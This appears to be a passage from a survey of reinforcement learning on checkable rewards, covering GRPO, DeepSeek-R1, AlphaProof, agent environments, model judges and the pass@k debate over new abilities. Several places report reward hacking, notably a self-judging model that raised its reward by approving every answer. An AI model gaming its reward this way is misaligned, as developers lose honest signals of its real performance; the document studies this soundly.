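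They tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice medical questions, average accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for training on correctness alone. Training on the preference score alone produced answers that were inconclusive or that the grading program couldn't read. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, the combined method scored 59.5%, compared with 57.7% for correctness alone and 54.7% for preference alone. The gains and the models are small, but the results suggest that learned preferences still help when a program can check the final answer. A program can't check a letter or a summary in this way, so the reward still has to come from people, or from models that apply standards people wrote.

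## Rewards from answers that can be checked

A program that compares a mathematics answer with the known result won't reward a wrong answer for being fluently written, as a human rater might. The program also needs so little computation that it can grade millions of attempts. Developers train most reasoning models with such verifiable rewards.

### What a program can check

For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program can find it. The program treats equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. Code has to pass a set of tests, and a proof has to be a *formal proof*, written in a language that a computer can read.

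These checks differ in how much they cover. An answer check covers only the last line. A model that guesses on a four-option question earns the reward a quarter of the time, and when it does, the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, so a sorting program that crashes on an empty list will pass if no test includes one. A proof checker covers the whole argument, but someone first has to state the theorem in the checker's formal language.

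*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of the problems used in training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct.

### One training step with GRPO

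DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a version of PPO without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program gives each one a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where the standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

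Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If seven were correct, each would get 0.38, and the wrong answer would get −2.65.

If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. Using 16 attempts lowers this to 44% but takes twice the compute. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step.

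GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a small KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced this reference every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained. In one stage of training, DeepSeek set the clipping limit ε at 10, where PPO typically uses 0.2, so an answer could become 11 times as likely before clipping stopped encouraging further increases. A lower limit removed the learning signal from many tokens, and a higher one risked making training unstable.

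The critic that GRPO leaves out is usually about as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. A critic would also have to predict the final reward from a half-finished solution that the model may later revise. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory and less tuning.

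### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced reasoning models to the public in 2024 with o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, credited large-scale RL with teaching o1 to make good use of its *chain of thought*, the working a model writes before its answer. The model ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests, and its results improved with more RL and with more time to think. But the announcement didn't describe the training in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

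DeepSeek supplied one a few months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero, the simpler experiment, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked examples because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model tried.

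DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a score for using the markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such reward models in large-scale training. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which works out at about 5.3 million answers.

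The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors. On a separate set of problems sorted by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

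Some AIME problems may have appeared in the base model's training text, since DeepSeek's filter could miss paraphrases. But the base model scored 15.6% after training on that same text, so leaked problems can't easily explain the improvement. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's data ended.

The model's answers became much longer as training went on, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as behaviour the model developed by itself, which is largely right, but the researchers influenced it too. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The longer limit may also have contributed to the use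 of "wait", which was rare before step 4,000 and became common only after about step 8,000.

Guo and colleagues use the term "pure" RL only for the training that followed pretraining. The base model had already trained on a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly gained some of those models' knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of RL creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

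### What the R1 recipe added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. The model was also poor at writing and at general questions, for which it had received no reward. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. **Examples.** The model imitated thousands of readable solutions. DeepSeek made them by filtering R1-Zero's correct answers, then having people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style.
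2. **RL on checkable problems.** An additional reward equalled the share of words in the intended language.
3. **More examples.** The model imitated about 600,000 reasoning samples, mostly its own correct answers, and 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. **RL on everything.** Automatic checks scored the reasoning problems, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

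According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), rule-based rewards came first because early reasoning skills are fragile, and learned rewards could have disrupted them before they were established. Even in the last stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
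|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training a model only for correct answers does not reward readability, and making the model readable can lower its accuracy. Imitating a small set of readable solutions made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The next stage of RL recovered most of the loss. R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on the Chinese olympiad, and it scored lower on a test of graduate-level science, at 71.5% against 75.8%. In an experiment on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent but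 slightly reduced programming scores.

DeepSeek puts the cost of training both models at about $294,000, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this. The total covers RL and the preparation of examples, but not the training of the base model.

### AlphaProof

Formal languages such as Lean make it possible to train on proofs as well. In Lean, a user states a goal and works towards it in steps. Lean rejects invalid steps and, after each valid one, shows what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, then look for a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. Choosing k = m + n leaves one line of algebra, which Lean can confirm. The remaining goal resembles a position in a board game and each step resembles a move, so a program can learn to prove theorems much as AlphaZero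 learned chess.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which DeepMind built on this idea. AlphaProof searches for a proof, and Lean checks each attempt. The network is trained on the successful attempts and then guides the search on further problems. This training needs many theorems, and mathematicians have written relatively few in Lean, so DeepMind had problems translated into Lean automatically. Nature Asia reports that this produced 80 million statements. A badly translated problem is often still useful for training, because Lean checks the proof against the translated statement rather than the original problem.

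On the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it works on them. It generates millions of variants of each problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the results. A person who is stuck might similarly try a special case first.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) said this was the first time AI had reached silver-medal standard. The result is stronger evidence of reasoning than a good score on a test with numerical answers, because the problems were new and a lucky guess can't pass a proof checker.

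### From single answers to agents

A model that answers a mathematics problem gets no feedback until the program scores its answer, whereas an agent has to act, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the surrounding program that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results.

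To train an agent, developers package each task as an *RL environment*, which lets the agent attempt the task thousands of times. If the task is to fix a bug, the environment contains the faulty code, a description of the bug, an isolated computer that runs the agent's commands, a limit on the length of each attempt, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. It must also restore the original code after every attempt, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

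The simplest way to score a long task is to give one reward at the end, such as 1 if all the tests pass, but this leaves the credit-assignment problem unsolved. Developers can instead give partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, or have another model score each step. The training update usually skips text returned by tools, because the model didn't write it.

Good environments take a lot of work to build, partly because someone has to make the checks. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 contest problems whose original tests weren't public. It had a model write programs that generated test inputs, discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong ones. Contest problems are an easy case because thousands of people have already submitted solutions. A task such as reorganising a company's accounts has no archive of past attempts. Tasks on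 websites are also difficult because a live site changes and can't be reset, so developers may have to build a working copy.

Running the checks also takes time. If the tests for one software repair take ten minutes, a step of 512 attempts needs about 85 hours of computer time for testing alone. Guo and colleagues say that slow evaluation kept them from using RL extensively on software engineering. R1 consequently improved much less there than in programming contests, where tests run quickly. It solved 49.2% of a set of real software faults, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot model, while its contest rating was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3.

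### When an exact check is too strict

An environment also needs a reward that a weak model can sometimes earn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each question, such as where a film's director was born, required two to four linked facts. When the model wrote a query, the program paused it, added five passages to its text and let it continue. An attempt ended when the model gave an answer or reached ten turns or 8,192 tokens.

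Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards and kept everything else the same. The first gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 for anything else. The second gave partial credit for shared words using F1, a measure that combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", the exact-match reward is 0, but F1 is 0.8. The third also used F1, but gave 0.1 to a completely wrong answer in the correct format.

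The researchers trained three models with each reward and tested them on seven sets of questions. The untrained model matched the reference answer exactly on 9.2% of questions. After up to 180 training steps, the models rewarded for exact matches had the lowest average on this measure, at 27.1%, compared with 30.5% for those rewarded for F1 and 30.7% for those rewarded for F1 with the format credit.

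Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the exact-match reward too often gave all five attempts at a question a 0, which left GRPO no difference in scores to learn from. F1 could still score a near miss above a nonsense answer. The researchers didn't record how often all five scores tied, so they couldn't confirm this.

On questions with several linked facts, the models trained for exact matches left 22.8% of attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for models trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained on F1 with the format credit. When the exact-match models did finish after two searches, the most successful number of searches, they were slightly more accurate than the others. An exact-match reward is 0 for both a wrong answer and an unfinished attempt, so a model that is usually wrong rarely gets a higher reward by finishing.

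The finding comes from one small model and three runs per reward. If the rewards made no difference, exact match would still come last in all three runs about one time in 27. With longer training, one of the exact-match models improved from 24.9% to 31.8% and overtook one of the models it was compared with. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters that found the opposite, because models trained on F1 stopped giving answers. The experiment shows that the most accurate measure of success can be a poor reward for a model that rarely succeeds, but not that partial credit is always better.

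### Practice in 2026 and what developers disclose

Lambert describes a 2026 practice of training separate specialist models and using AI graders where no program can check the work. This practice also suits agents, since a coding agent and a search agent need different environments. After training, a developer can also use a grader to choose among several attempts at the same task.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, illustrate how much a grader can add. They pooled the attempts of all the agents on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. At least one attempt was correct on 98.9% of the tasks, while their own system, which used a model to choose the best attempt, completed 86.5%. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in choosing the right attempt.

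Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the ability of this year's agents comes from RL. Jayadas and colleagues say verifiable rewards are central to most recent progress on reasoning tests. To measure their contribution in a particular model, a researcher would need its scores before and after RL, a description of the environments, and the computing power used in each stage. DeepSeek published nearly all of this for R1. OpenAI said o1's reasoning came from large-scale RL but didn't describe the reward, the training problems or the algorithm.

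The gap is wider for the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. Anyone with a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is correct, but the proof doesn't show how the system that produced it was trained. Developers don't appear to have published before-and-after scores for these systems like those for R1-Zero. They have good reason to use RL here, since a proof checker provides an almost ideal reward, but their use of it is an inference, not something they have disclosed. More details may come later. DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad result in July 2024 and published the full method in November 2025.

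### Tasks without a clean check

Many questions have a right answer that a simple program would fail to recognise. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the example of asking whether quantum physics is deterministic. If the reference answer is "No", an exact-match program rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic".

The method calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities. The model writes several pieces of working for the question. The method gives the most weight to those most likely to lead to the submitted answer, then measures how likely they are to lead to the reference answer. For a question whose answer was 14, a submitted 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received almost nothing. In tests on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, when the training questions came from subjects such as physics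 and finance, this reward did better on average than both exact matching and a separate grading model. But it still needs a reference answer, and partial credit for 13 is questionable when the task is to count something.

An essay has no reference answer, but a model can grade it with a rubric. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. One model turned each prompt into a checklist, another judged whether the response met each item, and the reward was the share of items met. The researchers chose instructions that a program could also check, so they could measure the judge's mistakes.

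The judge found separate questions much easier than one overall verdict. The larger of two judges recognised only 55% of fully correct responses when it assessed each response as a whole, but 86% of the requirements that a response had met when it assessed them one at a time. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 73.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, about three-quarters of the improvement it achieved with a perfect rule-based check.

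The results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. When Dash and colleagues used the untrained model as the judge, training brought no improvement. When the model judged its own answers and the same updates changed both its writing and its judging, its score fell to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model could raise its reward more easily by approving every answer than by writing better ones. With several safeguards, including examples with known verdicts, the score rose modestly from its starting point to 77.0% after 100 steps.

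Kwok and colleagues make a judge more precise by using its uncertainty. A judge that rates work from 1 to 20 normally reports only its most probable score, so two attempts often tie. If it gives a 60% probability to 15 and 40% to 16, their method records 15.4. These finer scores raised the judge's accuracy at picking the successful one of two attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the scores were used as a reward, a robot-control system needed a little over half as much experience to learn as it did with a reward only at the end. On mathematics problems, the reduction was only about a tenth.

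These experiments mostly use tasks where someone can eventually establish the correct answer, so the researchers know that the judges helped. Essays, strategy and research are harder to check. A checklist can require an essay to state a thesis and quote accurately, but a dull essay can meet every such requirement. If the checklist also requires the essay to be interesting, the judge has to rely on taste again. A business strategy produces a result, but perhaps only once and after several years, and the result depends partly on luck. An environment can simulate the market, but the agent then learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in the real market.

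Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard it is for humans. They describe tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem. Research contains both kinds of task. A proof checker can confirm the answer to a mathematical question, but researchers may need decades to decide whether the question was worth asking, and nobody finds out what the researcher would have discovered by choosing a different question.

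## Does reward training create new abilities?

R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME mathematics competition could mean that the model learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, or that it became reliable at problems the base model already solved occasionally. Researchers have disputed which explanation is right since 2025. If RL only makes existing skills reliable, pretraining limits what any amount of reward training can achieve.

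### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 attempts fail. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

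1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has only two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores nearly three times as high as the base model. The base model takes the lead at seven attempts, and by 256 attempts it almost always solves both problems. The trained model never solves the second, because training in this example made one skill reliable but eliminated another.

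The trained model is better for a user who wants a single answer, because 256 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one. But if RL had taught the model to solve new problems, it should still outperform the base model when both get many attempts at each problem.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In one training run that the researchers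 tracked step by step, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model can guess a correct numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers. The model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right on an elementary mathematics test, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME. Programming results showed the same pattern, even though a guess almost never passes all the tests.

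The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, a process called *distillation*, scored well above its base model at every k.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods don't add fundamentally new reasoning. They suggest that the models may explore too little or may need to interact with an environment over several turns. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

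### A few changed decisions

Several studies from 2026 support the view that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 elementary mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. But this is a fairly easy test of that view, because the base model solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts.

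Du and colleagues also found that, in a similar model, RL mostly strengthened internal signals connected with layout, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When they boosted those signals in the base model without any RL, they recovered about 80% of the improvement. Much of that improvement came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. When the researchers ignored formatting and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training added some reasoning ability.

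In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested a model with 14 billion parameters on 30 mathematics problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems to 19, which could easily be chance. The 10 problems the base model never solved in 64 attempts remained unsolved after RL, which is a more useful finding. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, so we can't tell from this experiment what longer training would have done.

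Another experiment traced most of the gain to a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a model with 4 billion parameters whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. They had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The inserted tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

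The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once steered, but the steering may involve a lot of skill. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, and 4% of them is about 250 decisions. A weak chess player who took a master's advice on one move in 25 would probably win more games, but the advice would contain knowledge the player lacked.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain without the trained model, by favouring whole answers that were already probable under the base model. This added 2.4 to 3.5 points on an easier test but did not consistently raise scores on the AIME. At least under their limit on answer length, RL did more than make the base model's probable answers even more probable.

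### Why answers become less varied

A model can easily lose a rare solution during training. In the two-problem example, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts at the second problem would fail, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, updates for other problems change the same parameters, so the rare solution can disappear without ever receiving a low score.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the loss of variety by counting the different ways a model began its answers to the same problem. Across 16 answers, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. Differently worded answers can use the same method, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, had a language model identify the strategy behind each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL.

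Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since a strategy it uses only 5% of the time could easily not appear in 16 answers.

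Making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly doesn't fully restore what it lost. When Yue and colleagues made its choices as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Borrowing selected tokens worked better in the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues. The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, and was nearly as accurate on a single attempt. Running both models at every token takes a lot of computation, but the result suggests that a large gain in accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety so much.

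### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a task from a collection of logic puzzles that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The pass@1024 gain is stronger evidence than a gain in ordinary accuracy that RL widened the range of problems the model could solve, because the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem.

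The software company Databricks reports a similar widening in *KARL* (2026), which describes agents that answer questions by searching large collections of documents. One agent learned to write reports from biomedical papers. After three rounds of RL, the better of two attempts by this agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the starting model.

A second agent searched for people, places or things that met several conditions. Databricks excluded questions from the training if the starting model had failed them in all 16 attempts, but the trained agent still solved 37.2% of those questions at least once. The starting model would probably have solved some of them too with more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question often fails 16 times in a row, yet it has a 56% chance of at least one success in the next 16 attempts.

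The agent also became better at summarising its search history, which it had to do whenever the history grew too long. When Databricks had the trained agent write these summaries for the starting model, the starting model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. RL had therefore improved a skill that could also help another model. But KARL's tests stop at 16 attempts, and base models often need many more to match trained ones.

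**Curriculum training.** When a model always fails a problem, an obvious remedy is to help it succeed once. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) let a model try each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. In each of three rounds, they chose 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it. The model first imitated a stronger model's worked solutions to these problems, then practised with ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

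Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The method does extend what a model can solve, but the gain can't be attributed to reward alone, because imitating a stronger model also extended the range of solvable problems in the study by Yue and colleagues. The small number of worked solutions suggests that RL contributed a good deal.

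**Prolonged training.** Short runs may stop before a model finds anything new. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the criticism that researchers often end RL after a few hundred steps. Cheng and colleagues, for example, trained for 200 steps. A longer run has to avoid *entropy collapse*, in which the model settles on a narrow set of outputs. Its attempts at a problem then become so similar that their rewards barely differ, which leaves the model little to learn from.

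*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs. To keep the answers varied, the researchers allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and skipped problems that the model always solved or always failed. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with a recent version of the model being trained, much as DeepSeek had done.

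Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These results show that RL can keep improving a model for much longer than most experiments last. But pass@1 also rises when a model more reliably solves problems it could already sometimes solve, so the gains don't prove that it can solve new ones. In addition, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

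### A closer look at agents that search

An agent is limited by both the number of attempts it gets and the number of actions it can take in each one. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", it has to search for the director and then for that person's nationality. An agent that can search only once per attempt will fail however many attempts it gets, unless it already knows part of the answer.

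In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction each. They compared a starting model with 7 billion parameters with two versions trained on the same 200 questions, one by imitating expert searches and the other by RL. The table shows how many of the 100 problems of each type each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. When models could search, they had up to five rounds per attempt.

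| Task | Starting model | Imitation | RL | Gained through RL | Lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues call the gain on independent searches small and the gain on chained searches substantial, but RL added a net four problems in both cases. The training contained no mathematics, so the mathematics row doesn't test RL on mathematics. It does show how much the counts can vary, since three problems were gained and three were lost.

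If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would include at least five gains about 11% of the time. The two types of search together had ten gains and two losses, and a result at least that favourable would occur only about 2% of the time under the same assumption. So RL probably expanded what the agent could do in search within 64 attempts, but the data don't support the claim that chaining was the reason.

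Chaining mattered more when RL was compared with imitation. On chained searches, RL solved nine problems that imitation missed and missed one that imitation solved. The imitating model had settled on fewer ways of searching, averaging 14.7 different query sequences per problem. The starting model averaged 40.1 and the RL model 45.5, so RL doesn't always reduce variety.

With a single attempt at chained searches, the RL model's accuracy was 33.5%, against 36.3% for the starting model. The RL model moved ahead at around four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in mathematics. Neither model gained much from more than two rounds of search. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, especially those that made better use of what it found. RL could therefore have widened the range of problems the agent can solve without creating any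 new strategy.

### What might reconcile the results

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned, which removed a major uncertainty. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On new problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points when the practice problems took 11 to 14 operations, a length the base model could sometimes solve. Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, didn't produce these gains.

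The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains. They argue that tests of ordinary mathematics and code show no new abilities because pretraining has already covered those subjects well. The BoxNet result fits this explanation, since the base model started with a low success rate on that task. But the experiment used tiny models and artificial problems, and doesn't show how much pretraining leaves uncovered in a large model.

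RL also seems to work only when the model has already seen simple examples of the kind of problem being trained. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue put the arithmetic problems in a new setting, RL helped only if simple examples of that setting had made up about 1% of the pretraining data. It failed with 0.1% or none. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for problems that chain several calculations together. After a model had imitated two-part examples, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without any chained examples, RL didn't help, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

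However, an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict. *OMEGA* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. In its mathematics tests, RL strengthened separate skills, but the models usually failed on problems that required two of them together. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

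Greater reliability can look like a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must get ten independent steps right and succeeds at each one half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will usually all fail. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. On a pass@64 test, the agent would probably appear to have gained a new ability, although it learned no new kind of step. This may partly explain why studies of agents have been more favourable to RL than studies of short mathematics problems.

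Whether reward training creates new abilities becomes a meaningless question if the number of attempts, k, is large enough. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's abilities as whatever it could do with unlimited attempts. By that standard, a model that gives every token some probability can already do everything. Yet AlphaZero learned its chess strategies from reward, even though a player moving at random could in principle play a champion's game.

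A better measure is the average number of attempts needed for one success. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training that raised the success rate to 50% would give the model a skill it previously lacked for practical purposes. RL is unlikely to achieve this by training on that problem directly, because the model would almost never produce a success to reward. It might succeed in stages if training on easier problems gradually raised the success rate on the harder one, as the arithmetic experiments suggest.

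### What each reading implies for general AI

If RL mainly brings out abilities that pretraining has supplied, more general systems will depend on better base models, with wider data and perhaps more human expertise. RL would still be very useful, because a system that works alone for hours needs to be right nearly every time, and usually nobody can check hundreds of attempts. But RL couldn't be relied on to discover what human text leaves out.

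If RL can build new abilities, developers have more reason to invest in exploration, environments and problems slightly too hard for the current model. Each new skill could help the model solve harder problems, and this process could continue past human level wherever a program can check the results. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that RL combines and extends skills the model already has in some form. That could still lead to large advances, since much human invention also combines known ideas, but no study here shows that the process can continue indefinitely.

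Results from small open models may not apply to frontier systems. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and several trained for only a few hundred steps. R1-Zero was far larger and trained for much longer. A larger base model occasionally succeeds at more kinds of problems, which gives RL more to reinforce, but it may also have less room to improve on familiar tests. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger at the frontier.

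To test whether RL creates new abilities, researchers would need to measure a frontier model's pass@k before and after RL, using problems absent from its pretraining data and enough attempts per problem (k) to detect rare successes. Developers rarely release the base models needed for this test.

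## What more computing power buys

Most of the experiments in which RL failed to add new abilities were small and short. If RL is a route to general AI, larger runs should do better, and results should keep improving as developers add computing power. Pretraining has long improved in this way. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025).

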